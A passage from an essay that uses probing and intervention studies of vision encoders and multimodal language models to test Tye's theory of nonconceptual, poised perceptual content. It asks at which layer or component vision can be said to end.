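If the order of the layers came from the design of the network, encoders of the same design should have similar peaks. Li and colleagues ran their probe on four encoders of about the same size and got quite different results:

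| Encoder | Training task | Best accuracy | Position of best layer (0 = first, 1 = last) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2-Large | Match different crops of a picture | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| Supervised ViT-Large | Predict category labels | 84.2% | 0.39 |
| CLIP ViT-Large | Match pictures to captions | 82.9% | 0.65 |
| MAE ViT-Large | Fill in hidden patches | 76.3% | 0.13 |

(The position for MAE means little, because its accuracy is barely above the 72.6 per cent baseline.)

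The order in which surfaces and categories become readable also depends on training. *Analyzing Local Representations* found that patches in a supervised encoder could be classified slowly better from the first layer to the eighth, after which accuracy levelled off. In Sanghavi's supervised encoder, depth was read most accurately at layers 5 to 8. Category therefore seems to be about as readable as it gets in supervised encoders by the time depth is most readable, so no layer clearly represents surfaces without categories. Zhou and colleagues found that orientation peaked early in MAE and in iBOT, whose training combines features of MAE's and DINOv2's, but that the peaks for depth and segmentation were not sharply separated in either encoder.

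Training on captions has a large effect on the last layers. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a large encoder to match pictures and videos to captions, then tested each layer on a range of tasks. Some intermediate layers came close to DINOv2 on depth and other spatial tasks, but most of this advantage was gone by the last layer. They found a similar pattern in other encoders, where performance on tasks that had little in common with the training task tended to peak in the middle layers and fall towards the end.

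They suggest that the final layers build the single summary of the picture that the encoder compares with a caption. The exact slant of a board doesn't matter for matching a caption such as "a striped board on a table". On this account, surface information is hard to read in the last layers because training rewards matching captions there, and the encoder's output in the engineering sense is one of the worst places to look for a sketch.

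Bolya and colleagues' results seem to conflict with Probe3D, which found little depth information in CLIP. Probe3D's multi-layer probe had access to CLIP's intermediate layers, so the conflict can't be explained by probing only the last layer. The training method probably matters. Bolya and colleagues changed the standard CLIP recipe step by step and tested each version on object detection. The changes improved the best layer's score by almost 10 points, while the last layer stopped improving after the first change. Two of the changes also moved the best layer deeper into the network: increasing the image size during training and using attention to combine the patches into the final summary.

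Later training can move the peaks again. When Bolya and colleagues trained their encoder further as part of a model that answers questions about pictures, the last layer became the best in every category of language task they tested. These included finding the object that a phrase describes, a task the extra training data had not covered. Training for robot control can have the opposite effect. *From Recovery to Drop-off* (2026) compared a multimodal model with a version tuned to produce actions, and found that depth was much harder to read from the last seven layers of the tuned version.

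Because of these shifts, "layer 18" or "the middle layers" probably doesn't identify a sensory level in encoders generally. Damage to a given visual area tends to have similar effects in different people, but researchers have to find an encoder's levels separately for each trained network, and sometimes again after further training.

### Concepts with and without captions

Training a vision encoder on captions or category labels might seem to rule out nonconceptual content, since both describe images using the concepts of the people who wrote them. If so, the self-supervised encoders DINOv2 and DINOv3 would be better places to look for a purely sensory level.

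But an encoder can develop groupings that match nouns without seeing any text. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) measured how closely the grouping of vectors matched nouns at different depths. In the two largest DINOv3 models tested, this match improved from the middle layers onward, as it did in CLIP and SigLIP2, another encoder trained on captions. In DINOv3-Large, the match was clearly better than in an untrained network mainly at the last layer. *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (2026) likewise found that vision models classified pictures best at the final block, except for DINOv3's largest model, whose performance reached a plateau.

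These groupings resemble the perceptual categories that Block distinguishes from concepts. An encoder can place pictures of dogs close together because dogs look alike, even if nothing else in the network can combine *dog* with other information. The results are therefore evidence about at which layers an image's category becomes explicit, but they do not show whether the late layers contain concepts in the sense that matters to Tye.

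Learned associations also complicate the search for Tye's exact shades. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) gave encoders greyscale pictures of objects and trained one probe to predict each object's usual colour and another to identify the object. In about 55 to 65 per cent of cases in the later layers of most encoders, the colour probe predicted the usual colour of whatever object the other probe identified.

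The pictures contained no colour, so the colour probe must have relied on shape, texture or category. In some encoders it did well at layers where object recognition had not yet peaked, which suggests that it didn't always rely on the same information as the object probe. A probe that outputs "yellow" for an ordinary photograph of a banana may be relying on the usual colour of bananas. A fair test for shade would use objects like the striped one, whose particular brown nobody could guess from its shape.

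### Surfaces and categories in one sum

Each layer adds its output to a running sum, so information about surfaces can remain once information about categories appears. If the vectors for tilt and for *board* point in different directions, separate probes can read both from the total.

Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that the vectors have plenty of room for this. When they kept only the 64 directions that mattered most to each depth probe, the probes did nearly as well as before at almost every layer, in all three encoders. Depth therefore takes up a small part of the space, and the remaining directions can carry other information.

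A decline in a probe's score is therefore ambiguous. A later layer may have cancelled the depth information, or added something that partly overlaps with it, so that a linear probe can no longer separate the two. In Sanghavi's encoder, depth was still somewhat easier to read from the last layer than from the random network. Sanghavi describes the last layer as discarding geometric information, but the scores show only that a linear probe can recover less of it.

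Even the last layer contains several places where a representation can be probed. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) trained probes at different places inside the final layer of a vision transformer and averaged their accuracy over 18 datasets. Probes on the running sum averaged 66.0 per cent. Those on the small network inside the same layer averaged 64.3 per cent at its first step and 68.2 per cent at the next. These averages are close, but on a dataset of food photographs the best of these places beat the running sum by 7 percentage points.

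For Tye's purposes, it may be better to look for a set of directions than for a layer. His theory concerns representations, and a brain area could also contain some neurons that represent surfaces and others that represent something else. The counterpart of Marr's sketch would then be the directions that carry depth, orientation and edges, wherever in the network they persist. Researchers could keep only those directions and check whether a new probe could still read categories from them.

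But this would give up the point where the module passes on its result, which Tye's account relies on. A set of directions that runs through a dozen layers has no obvious end, and the layers that add information about categories work on the same sum that carries information about surfaces. Something other than the order of the layers would have to mark that point, most plausibly how later components use the information.

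### Whether the network uses what a probe can read

A probe can decode information that the network never uses. To show that later stages use a property, researchers have to alter the network's representation of it and see whether the network's output changes.

For the "intervention" in their title, Zhou and colleagues removed directions from the vectors and passed the altered vectors to the depth probe, but not to the rest of the encoder. The results therefore concern only how the probe estimates depth.

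Sanghavi made two attempts to go further. The first removed the direction that the depth probe reads:

h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ

Here h is a patch's vector and ŵ is a vector of length 1 in the probe's direction. Removing that direction raised the error in the depth readings by 49 to 165 per cent, depending on the layer, while removing a random direction usually made almost no difference. But a probe that reads one direction is bound to fail without it. Sanghavi concedes that the experiment shows what the probe depends on, not that the model uses depth to classify pictures.

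The second experiment altered the network as it ran. Sanghavi took 20 pairs of pictures with very different depths, gave the patches of one picture the other's value along the depth direction, and changed nothing else. Probes at later layers measured how much of the change remained. After a swap at layer 1, only 12 per cent remained at layer 2. After a swap at layer 8, 76 per cent remained at layer 9 and 18 per cent at layer 12.

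Sanghavi infers that the network partly works out depth afresh at each layer instead of just carrying it along. That may be right, but the probes could explain the result more simply. Each layer has its own probe, which reads its own direction. If the directions for layers 8 and 12 differ, the probe at layer 12 will register only part of the swapped value, even if all of it is still in the running sum. An effect on later probes also doesn't show that any layer uses the swapped value, because a change that stays in the sum will affect those probes either way.

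Li and colleagues came closest to testing whether the model uses the binding information. At layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, they took the part of each patch's vector that their probe used for binding and shuffled it among the patches of the picture. They then scored segmentation by how well the predicted regions overlapped with the real ones. The score for categories fell from 44.1 to 39.2 per cent, and the score for separate objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2 per cent. When they instead gave all the patches of an object the same average binding signal, the score for separate objects rose from 35.1 to 37.0 per cent.

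Li and colleagues got those scores by training new segmentation components on the altered vectors. The scores show that the binding signal is useful to these components, but the components weren't part of the original encoder.

Shuffling also raised DINOv2's own training loss from 0.618 to 0.675. This loss is lower when different views of a picture give matching results. Shuffling half of the signal raised it less. Here the altered vectors passed through the encoder's remaining layers and made its own results worse, which is evidence that those layers use something in the shuffled part.

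It is less certain that the later layers use binding as such. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed their probe cleanly separates binding from a patch's other features. If it doesn't, shuffling also moved some colour or texture to the wrong patches, which would make the results worse whether or not the later layers used binding. Shuffling a randomly chosen part of the vectors, of the same size, would help to separate these explanations. Attention weights in the middle layers also correlated with the binding signal, but only modestly (0.16 and 0.20).

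None of these experiments shows that an encoder uses depth or tilt. A direct test would change the tilt information at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, where it is easiest to read, and measure the effect on the encoder's final vectors or training loss. It would compare this effect with that of an equally large change in another direction, and check that a category probe on layer 18 still gave the same answers. If changing the striped object's tilt made the encoder worse at matching two crops of the photograph, later layers would be using tilt.

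Even a positive result would establish only part of what Tye means by "poised". An encoder's task may be to match crops or captions, and it has nothing that corresponds to a belief about which edge of the object is further away. The system that receives the encoder's vectors determines whether tilt can affect an answer about which edge is further.

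## Where vision ends in a model that joins an encoder to a language model

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical route from a picture to an answer. After the encoder, the connector merges each block of four neighbouring patches into one vector, so a 14 by 14 grid of patches becomes 49 *image tokens*. (A token is one item in the sequence that a language model processes, whether it comes from a picture or from text.)

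Vision might end at any of four places on this route:

1. the encoder layer that the connector reads
2. the connector's output
3. the early layers of the language model
4. the layer at which information from the picture reaches the answer

### The encoder layer and the connector

Designers choose which encoder layer the connector reads. LLaVA-1.5, a widely copied model from 2023, uses layer 23 of a 24-layer encoder, so the encoder's last layer has no effect on its answers. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *Rethinking Visual Layer Selection in Multimodal LLMs* that most designers have made this choice by rule of thumb.

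*Instruction-Guided Fusion of Multi-Layer Visual Features in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared five versions of LLaVA-1.5 that each read a different layer. Layer 23 gave the best results overall, and layer 6 did badly on everything. Layer 24 did best on questions that require knowledge, though, layer 18 on charts and printed text, and layer 12 on fine-grained detail.

If the layer the connector reads is the output level, designers can move that level from layer 23 to layer 12 without changing anything the first 12 layers compute. On Tye's theory, the vectors at layer 12 would change from an intermediate step into a sensory output, even though their content stayed the same. Tye could accept this, since he defines the level partly by what comes after it. But then we can't tell from a diagram of the model whether the chosen layer has the right content.

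*Anchored, Not Graded* (Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues, 2026) reports a test for content of this kind, using pictures similar to the one of the striped object. Each picture showed two flat, dotted surfaces that met in a ridge or a valley. With no shading or outline, only the shapes, sizes and spacing of the dots indicated the slant. In the 32-layer encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a linear probe read slant best around layer 18, where it accounted for 88 per cent of the variation between pictures. It accounted for 77 per cent at the last layer and 83 per cent at the connector's output. The rise at the connector may come from the merging of neighbouring patches, or from the probe having more numbers to work with there.

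The connector's output is a better candidate than any encoder layer, because in a model like LLaVA-1.5 everything the language model receives from the picture passes through it. It also carries slant in an easily extracted form. However, Zhang and colleagues averaged the image tokens before applying the probe, so their result shows that the tokens together carry the scene's slant, but not that each token carries the slant at its own location, as a cell in Tye's map would.

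### Pictures that enter more than once

Some recent models have several connector outputs instead of one. Qwen3-VL takes vectors from three intermediate levels of the encoder as well as from the end, and passes each set through its own connector. *Multi-Layer Visual Feature Fusion in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) supports such designs with the finding that models did best when they combined encoder layers that represent pictures in distinct ways.

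In Qwen3-VL, the final encoder vectors become the image tokens at the start of the language model. The three intermediate sets join them over the first three layers:

x(l+1) = x(l) + f(x(l)) + m(l), for l = 1, 2, 3

x(l) is the set of image tokens that enter layer l of the language model, f is what that layer computes, and m(l) is the set of vectors from one intermediate level of the encoder. The language model therefore begins processing the picture before receiving all of it.

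In Qwen3-VL, an intermediate encoder vector goes to both the language model and the next encoder layer. Tye's distinction between a module's intermediate steps and its output does not hold in this arrangement, because the vector is both.

Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, found that the roles of the four sets of vectors differ between models and change with the picture, which complicates treating all four as one joint output. They recoloured one object in a photograph, for example turning a red bus blue. They then gave the recoloured version of the object to either the main entry (at the start of the language model) or the later entries, left the rest unchanged, and asked the model what colour the object was.

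In Qwen3-VL-8B, the change at the main entry switched 81 of 124 answers to blue, and the change at the later entries switched none. The results for DeepStack, the model that introduced the design, were the reverse: 6 of 128 answers switched through the main entry and 80 through the later ones. (DeepStack's later entries carry a sharper view of the picture, not intermediate encoder layers.)

The later entries can still affect Qwen3-VL's answers. In a test with striped shapes, Du and colleagues gave the later entries of the 32B version stripes running in a conflicting direction. This switched 20 per cent of the answers when the main entry received a sharp picture, and 81 per cent when it received a slightly blurred one. The blur alone caused no errors.

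Du and colleagues also removed entries altogether. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered 72.2 per cent of questions about objects' attributes without its later entries and 72.5 per cent with them. Removing either kind of entry lowered DeepStack's score by at most 3.5 points. A model can therefore receive the same information about the scene through several entries, any of which might determine the answer. I see no reason to call one of them the real output.

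### What the question can change

Encapsulation might mark where vision ends, even though the wiring does not. The question cannot affect an encoder that receives only the picture, or the connector after it. Within the language model, the small network in each layer works on every token separately, so information passes between tokens only through attention. The question's influence there depends on token order and on the *attention mask*, which determines which tokens can draw on which others. Most language models use a causal mask, so each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

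Suppose that the sequence contains two image tokens, for the top and bottom of the striped object, and one word. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each token be a single number: 2 for the top, 4 for the bottom, and 6 or 0 for the word, depending on which word it is. Each layer adds to a token the average of all the tokens that it can draw on. After one layer, the image tokens have these values:

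| Arrangement | Top, bottom if the word is 6 | Top, bottom if the word is 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal mask, picture first | 4, 7 | 4, 7 |
| Causal mask, word first | 6, 8 | 3, 6 |
| All tokens draw on each other | 6, 8 | 4, 6 |

With the picture first, the top becomes 2 + 2 = 4 and the bottom becomes 4 + (2 + 4)/2 = 7, whichever word follows. The next layer likewise computes the image tokens from 4 and 7 alone, so the word cannot affect them at any depth. The picture does affect the word, which becomes 10 or 2. In the other two arrangements, the word changes both image tokens at the first layer.

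Real tokens are long vectors and real attention weights are unequal, but the argument depends only on which tokens enter the calculation. The argument also applies to the later entries in Qwen3-VL, because their vectors come from the picture alone.

If the picture comes before the question, the image tokens are encapsulated from the question at every layer of the language model. Encapsulation then separates the image tokens from the tokens that follow them, but it does not identify a layer at which vision ends.

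A user can also easily remove this kind of encapsulation by typing the question before attaching the picture. Standing instructions and earlier parts of a conversation can affect the image tokens in the same way if they come before the picture.

*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) measured the effect by comparing image tokens at layer 18 of a language model with the same tokens when the model received only the picture. A similarity of 1 would mean that the vectors pointed the same way. With the question first, the average similarity was 0.86, and some patches were as low as 0.62. With the question last, the average was 0.91. The causal mask prevents later text from affecting the image tokens, so the question cannot have caused the drop from 1 to 0.91. That drop presumably comes from other text in the prompt, and part of the drop to 0.86 may too. When the question appeared both before and after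 the picture, the image tokens matched those from the question-first prompt exactly, as the mask requires.

In other models, image and text tokens can attend to each other. *VLA-Trace* (2026) gives the example of π0.5, a model that controls robots. In such a model, an instruction can affect the image tokens from the first shared layer, whether it comes before or after them, so image processing is encapsulated from the instruction only until that layer.

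Text can also influence the encoder through training. Qwen3-VL's developers first trained only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens, with the encoder and the language model frozen. They then trained all the parts together, on about a trillion tokens in the next stage alone. Errors in the predicted text therefore changed the encoder's weights, so what the encoder now computes from a photograph depends partly on text it helped to predict during training. But a user's question still cannot affect that computation, and the fixed weights seem to belong to the store of information that an encapsulated process is allowed to use.

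### Image tokens inside the language model

The language model seems to continue the work of vision after the connector, rather than only using what the image tokens already represent. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) describes experiments that switched off parts of the attention in three models with CLIP encoders. Normally the encoder's vectors carried information about categories in a form that the language model could use immediately. When those vectors combined less information from across the picture, the language model largely made up for it. Putting the parts of a scene together can therefore shift from the encoder to the language model.

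Depth also remains readable after the connector. *From Recovery to Drop-off* trained a probe of the same size at each of a language model's 36 layers to estimate depth from the image tokens. The score (1 is perfect) was about 0.71 at the first layer, fell to 0.66 near layer 8, and rose to 0.76 in the final layers. The reference depths came from a depth-estimation model, so the scores measure agreement with that model, not with measured distances. Still, they give no reason to place a surface map in the early layers, since depth becomes harder to read there and is easiest to read in the final layers.

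Whether the later layers are part of the visual module depends on how specialised a module has to be. Fodor's modules deal with a restricted subject matter, but a language model uses the same weights for words and image tokens. By Fodor's criterion, the connector is the last specifically visual component, although later layers still compute facts about surfaces.

### The route to the answer

Researchers trace where in a model the picture influences an answer by using *attention knockout*, which *Map the Flow* (2025) explains for models that process video. At chosen layers, they stop one group of tokens from attending to another by setting the relevant entries of the attention mask to minus infinity, which makes those attention weights zero. They then measure the relative change in the probability of the model's original answer. For example, if the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2 when the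 question tokens cannot attend to the image tokens in some group of layers, the change is −75 per cent, and the answer depended heavily on information passing from the image tokens to the question tokens in those layers.

*Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) used this method on models including LLaVA-1.5 and found a sequence of three transfers:

1. In the lower-to-middle layers, the question tokens draw on the picture generally.
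2. Slightly later, they draw mainly on the patches that matter for the question.
3. In the middle layers, the last token, from which the model produces its answer, draws on the question tokens.

The information that moves in the second transfer depends on the question, even though the transfer looks like a handover from vision to whatever produces the answer. If the question is about the striped object's top edge, the wall behind it may contribute little, whereas a person looking at the edge also experiences the wall. So the information that reaches the answer is too narrow to be the whole of Tye's map, and the question has already influenced which information gets there.

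The route also varies with the task. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gave the image tokens and the text tokens conflicting information and recorded which of them determined the answer. The last token drew directly on the image tokens when the task was to recognise objects, but information about spatial relations passed through the text tokens first. When locating an object, the models used the direct route for synthetic pictures but relied on the text tokens in 89.9 per cent of cases for natural ones.

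For Tye, these routes are the wrong way round. The direct one, which involves the least mixing with the question, carries the category that he excludes from phenomenal content. Spatial relations, which he includes, reach the answer by way of words. (The study did not test slant, which might take either route.)

The order of the prompt can stop visual information from passing through the text, because a causal mask prevents the words of a question from drawing on a picture that comes after them. In *Where the Image Sits*, Zhang (2026) tested models that choose between labelled options. Placing the picture at the end of the prompt changed 41.0 per cent of the choices and lowered accuracy by 18.6 points. The mask may explain part of this drop in accuracy, though the experiment did not isolate its effect.

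*How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on six tasks and found that by the last layers, most of the information that predicts the answer was on the language side, while the information available only from the visual side had declined. Some of the language-side information presumably came from the picture, but some could be a guess based on the question alone.

*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) provides the best evidence that spatial information at the connector's end of the route affects answers. The researchers used pictures with a red square on the left and a blue one on the right. They exchanged image tokens between the left and right strips of two such pictures to test whether an answer about the left square would switch to the colour of the right one. The results indicate that the models use the left-to-right order supplied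 by the encoder, and that both the background tokens and the tokens for the squares carry this order. This meets part of what Tye means by "poised", since the information affected answers without retraining. The format differs from Tye's map, though, where an object's location depends on which cell describes it and not on what the surrounding cells contain.

### Information that doesn't reach the answers

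Du and colleagues' bus shows that a model's answers can depend on colour at the main entry. The results for depth and slant are much less favourable. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared models' answers with what they could read directly from the same models' encoders. In the main experiments, the encoders and the language models were identical to the originals, because their developers had trained only the connectors between them. To check how far the answers depended on the picture at all, Fu and colleagues also asked the questions with a blank picture. For the model with a DINOv2 encoder, the results included:

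| Task | Chance | Read from the encoder | Model's answers | Answers with a blank picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which of two objects is nearer | 50% | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Match a point in a second view of a scene | 25% | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Match a part on a similar object | 25% | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |

The comparison for depth is somewhat unfair, because Fu and colleagues trained a probe to read depth from the encoder but did not train the language model on the task. The matching tasks needed no probe, because the researchers could choose the option whose vector was most similar to that of the original point. The full models still did no better than chance on these tasks.

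Fu and colleagues could still read the information after the connector and through most of the language model, with some sharp drops at the last layer. Adjusting the prompt helped little. When they trained one component at a time on 5,000 examples of each task, with the same number of adjustable weights, training the language model generally gave the largest improvement. This suggests that before this training, the language model fails to use information it receives.

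The failure is even clearer for slant. Zhang and colleagues asked several families of models for the angle of the dotted surfaces. Most answers were one of a few values, such as 0° or 45° in either direction, whatever the picture showed, and the median error was above 40°. But linear probes on the connector's output in three of the models were off by only 10° to 15° on average. People typically perceive only a little over half of the slant in such pictures, but their estimates increase smoothly with the real angle.

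Trouble turning a continuous quantity into words can't fully explain why language models report slant poorly, even if slant is available to them. When Zhang and colleagues asked only whether the surfaces formed a ridge or a valley, accuracy was still around chance, while a probe on the connector's output in Qwen2.5-VL-3B was right 96 per cent of the time. *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs* (2026) likewise found most models at chance when they had to say which object was nearer.

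After further training on labelled examples, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average slant error fell from 48.3° to 4.7°. But this training changed the connections in the language model, so it can't show that slant was already poised. Without such training, the connector's output contains slant, but this does not guide the model's answers. The slant resembles the orientation that DF could follow with her hand but not report, except that no other behaviour of the model is known to use the slant.

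### Shapes without names

The person at the table can see the shape of the striped object without having a name for it. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case by showing models a shape in one picture and asking which of four shapes in a second picture matched it. Some shapes were familiar, such as stars and circles, and others were randomly generated squiggles.

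Qwen3-VL-2B matched 29.0 per cent of the squiggles correctly, close to the 25 per cent expected by chance. Comparing the image tokens directly at the best layer of its language model matched 74.2 per cent of them correctly. For familiar shapes, the direct comparison was always right, and the model reached 97.3 per cent when it could reason in words first. Reasoning in words did not help with the squiggles, and in the larger Qwen3-VL-8B it lowered accuracy from 57.1 to 37.7 per cent. Shahgir and colleagues found that the models invented misleading descriptions of shapes they couldn't name.

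The details of a squiggle are a good candidate for nonconceptual content, because the image tokens distinguish them although the model has no word for them. But these details also have the least effect on the model's answers, so they fit Tye's condition that content be nonconceptual better than his condition that it be poised to affect beliefs and desires.

Tye could reply that the details are still poised if they would affect the answers once the model had the relevant concepts. Shahgir and colleagues came close to supplying those concepts by teaching models arbitrary names for the new shapes, and most of the gap closed. However, the training that taught the names may also have created new connections, not just new concepts. Training on the matching task itself worked even better, although it made the shapes harder to tell apart by the words researchers could read from their image tokens.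 Missing names therefore can't be the only reason for the failure.

To be available to something like belief, information from the picture must also be able to combine with what the system has stored. Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues, in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, found that models recalled about half as many facts about something when they had to identify it from a picture rather than from its name. An image token can therefore be enough to answer a question about the picture while giving much poorer access to stored knowledge than a name does.

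### Remembered facts

Stored knowledge can also override the picture. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fifth leg to a puma or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They asked five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, to count the altered parts. The models were always right about the original pictures, but on average they were right only 17.05 per cent of the time about the altered set, and 2.12 per cent for animals' legs. Overall, 75.70 per cent of the answers matched the usual fact or pattern. People with limited time scored between about 45 and 96 per cent.

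Memory doesn't explain all the errors. Vo and colleagues also made grids in which one cell broke a pattern they had invented, so the models could not have remembered the right number. The models counted the contents of that cell correctly only 22.44 per cent of the time, and more than half of their wrong answers fitted the pattern of the surrounding cells.

A probe on vision encoders distinguished the leg counts with 95.26 per cent accuracy. The five main models are closed to outsiders, so this result must come from other encoders. The probe could also have detected traces of the editing rather than the number of legs. If it did detect the number of legs, the error arises after the encoder, and remembered facts affect how the model uses visual information without changing the encoder's representation.

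The same models also failed on illusions such as the Müller-Lyer when Vo and colleagues altered the drawings so that the textbook answer became wrong, for instance by making the two lines differ in length. The models' accuracy on the altered versions was 23.74 per cent. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) also found that many models kept the same answer after such changes. In people, the persistence of the illusion is evidence of encapsulation. The models' answers are not evidence for or against it, because a model can answer from remembered facts even if its visual representation is accurate.

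A model can answer wrongly even when the visual information was poised, because poised content need not have an effect every time. We therefore have to distinguish information that something else overrides from information that cannot affect the answer.

A route seems to have existed in the counting experiments. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from the pictures, average accuracy rose from 17.05 to 38.14 per cent without any training. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, also improved the answers of several families of models without training, by highlighting the regions that the deeper layers of the language model had already picked out. For slant, Zhang and colleagues tried different wordings, added hints about the dots, put worked examples in the prompt and switched off each of 576 attention heads in turn (a head is one of the parallel attention calculations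 within a layer), but the answers stayed at a few fixed values. A count of legs may therefore be poised in some of these models, but the slant of a surface apparently is not poised in the models that Zhang and colleagues tested.

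## Models with no separate visual stage

Early-fusion models have no connector that all information from the image must pass through. If they contain a boundary between vision and whatever corresponds to thought, training must have produced it.

### How the designs work

In Chameleon, which Meta released in 2024, a separately trained component replaced each region of a picture with a code from a fixed list, and one transformer then processed the codes and the words in a single sequence. Chameleon had no vision encoder in the usual sense, though the component that produced the codes dealt only with pictures.

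Many newer models do without the codes. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) studied early-fusion models, in which each image patch passes through a single matrix and then joins the words in a shared transformer. They trained 457 models, including late-fusion models with a separate vision encoder. When trained from scratch with the same amount of computation, the two kinds made about the same prediction errors, though early fusion did slightly better at small sizes. After further training on questions about pictures, the early-fusion model averaged 47.6 per cent on five tests and the late-fusion model 46.8 per cent. A separate visual stage brought no clear advantage at this fairly small scale.

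*From Pixels to Words* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces NEO, a model that starts training divided into two groups of layers and ends it as one network. The first layers, called the "pre-Buffer", begin with random weights, and the remaining layers come from an existing language model. Diao and colleagues first trained the pre-Buffer on captioned pictures while keeping most of the language model frozen. They then trained all the layers together.

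When Diao and colleagues attached the pre-Buffer to a new language model and retrained the combination, it scored on average only 1.7 to 3.7 per cent below similar combinations that used the encoders CLIP, InternViT and SigLIP. These early layers had evidently learned to do much of what an encoder does. But the pre-Buffer also processes words, so it isn't specifically visual.

A second paper with the same main title, by Diao, Wang and colleagues (2026), extends the design to video and sets of pictures. In this model, NEO-ov, token i can draw on token j if

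j ≤ i, or i and j belong to the same picture

All patches of a photograph can therefore draw on each other, and on any text before the photograph, from the first layer. The larger NEO-ov came close to the similarly sized Qwen3-VL on MMMU, a test of university-level questions (68.1 against 69.6), but did worse at reading text in pictures (81.6 against 89.6). It did better on most of the spatial tests, which Diao and colleagues attribute to early interaction between pixels and words. The comparison can't establish that cause, because the two models also had different training data.

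### A visual stage that training produces

Google's Gemma 4 12B (2026) multiplies each 48-by-48-pixel patch by a single matrix and passes the result to a stack of 48 layers. Its standard input puts text before pictures, so the attention mask doesn't stop the text from affecting the image tokens.

Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, tested how much the text affects the image vectors. They gave the model 797 photographs with no caption, the right caption, or a caption from another photograph. At each layer they compared how the image vectors were arranged relative to one another, using a measure that equals 1 when the arrangement is the same. The measure stayed close to 1 up to layer 12 and then fell rapidly. In Inkling-Small, an encoder-free model from Thinking Machines Lab, the image tokens hardly changed up to layer 10 and changed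 only slightly after that.

So the first dozen layers of Gemma process a picture almost as they would if the text were absent, although the design allows the text to affect them. (Some layers let a token draw only on nearby tokens, which may explain part of the separation.)

A second experiment tested whether early mixing affects the accuracy of the answers. Harwath and colleagues used 1,142 questions that require both a picture and a sound recording. They ran the question, the picture and the sound through the early layers separately and combined them only afterwards. Both models answered as accurately as when all three were processed together from the first layer.

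I find the second experiment more convincing. The similarity measure summarises the whole arrangement of vectors, so a caption could change a small part of them, such as the direction that represents tilt, without lowering the similarity score much. For the wrong captions, Harwath and colleagues also averaged each photograph's vectors over 60 captions, which would hide effects that varied between captions. The second experiment avoids these problems because it measures answers, but it doesn't show whether early text affects details the questions didn't cover.

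Ogata and Nakashima (2026), in *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers*, provide evidence about what the early layers do. They trained probes to identify which of 31 kinds of thing, such as cows and sirens, a picture showed. In Gemma, accuracy rose from 8.4 per cent at the input to 95.5 per cent at layer 21. It rose similarly in two older encoder-free models, Fuyu and EVE. In Chameleon, accuracy also began low and peaked at layer 8. In Qwen3-VL, whose encoder has already processed the picture, accuracy was 94.2 per cent at the language model's input.

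The encoder-free models also seem to go through the same stages as an encoder. Their first layers arranged the pictures much as DINOv2's first layers do, and their deeper layers resembled its later ones. The language model in Qwen3-VL resembled a late layer of DINOv2 from the start.

To find out when Gemma stops depending on the image tokens, Ogata and Nakashima added random noise to them after one layer at a time and asked "Is this alive?" Noise at any layer up to about 23 reduced accuracy to what the model would have got by always giving the more common answer, while noise at later layers had no effect. By then, the information needed for the answer had moved from the image tokens to other tokens. We can therefore measure when this transfer is complete, even though no component in the design performs it.

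Two of the criteria for the output level give different results for Gemma. Its image tokens take in almost no information from the text until layer 12, but the answer depends on them until about layer 23. Category is easiest to read at layer 21. Ending the visual stage at layer 12 would therefore leave out much of the image processing, while ending it at layer 23 would include categories such as *cow* in its output.

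We also don't know whether layer 12 carries anything like Marr's sketch, because the probes tested for kinds of thing, not for depth, slant or edges. Ogata and Nakashima also averaged each picture's image tokens, so we can't tell from their results whether a token describes the surface at its own location.

They found a different pattern for sound. A probe on Gemma's audio tokens identified the source of a sound best at layer 6, with 87.7 per cent accuracy, but its accuracy was only 36.1 per cent at the last layer. Tye gives each sense its own output level, and these results suggest that one shared network could have different output levels for sight and hearing.

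The early visual stage may take time to develop. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, a 2026 study of encoder-free training, prediction error on multimodal data fell slowly, then dropped sharply. Attention to image tokens at layer 12 of an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 0.217 before the drop to 0.645 after it, close to the level in a model with an encoder. A plausible explanation is that the rest of the network could make little use of the image tokens until the early layers had learned to extract information from them.

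### Experts for pictures and for words

Some models use a *mixture of experts*, which replaces the small network in each layer with several alternatives, called *experts*. A router sends each token to one or a few of them, so we can see whether the model learns to use different weights for pictures and words.

Shukor and colleagues gave each layer eight experts and let the router learn which one should process each token. They measured how far an expert specialised with the score

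1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

p is the proportion of the expert's tokens that come from images. An expert that receives equal numbers of image and text tokens scores 0, one that receives 90 per cent image tokens scores 0.53, and one that receives only one kind scores 1. The average score was high in the early layers, fell in the middle and rose again in the last layers. Models that learned their own routing did better than models in which the researchers had assigned one expert to images and another to text.

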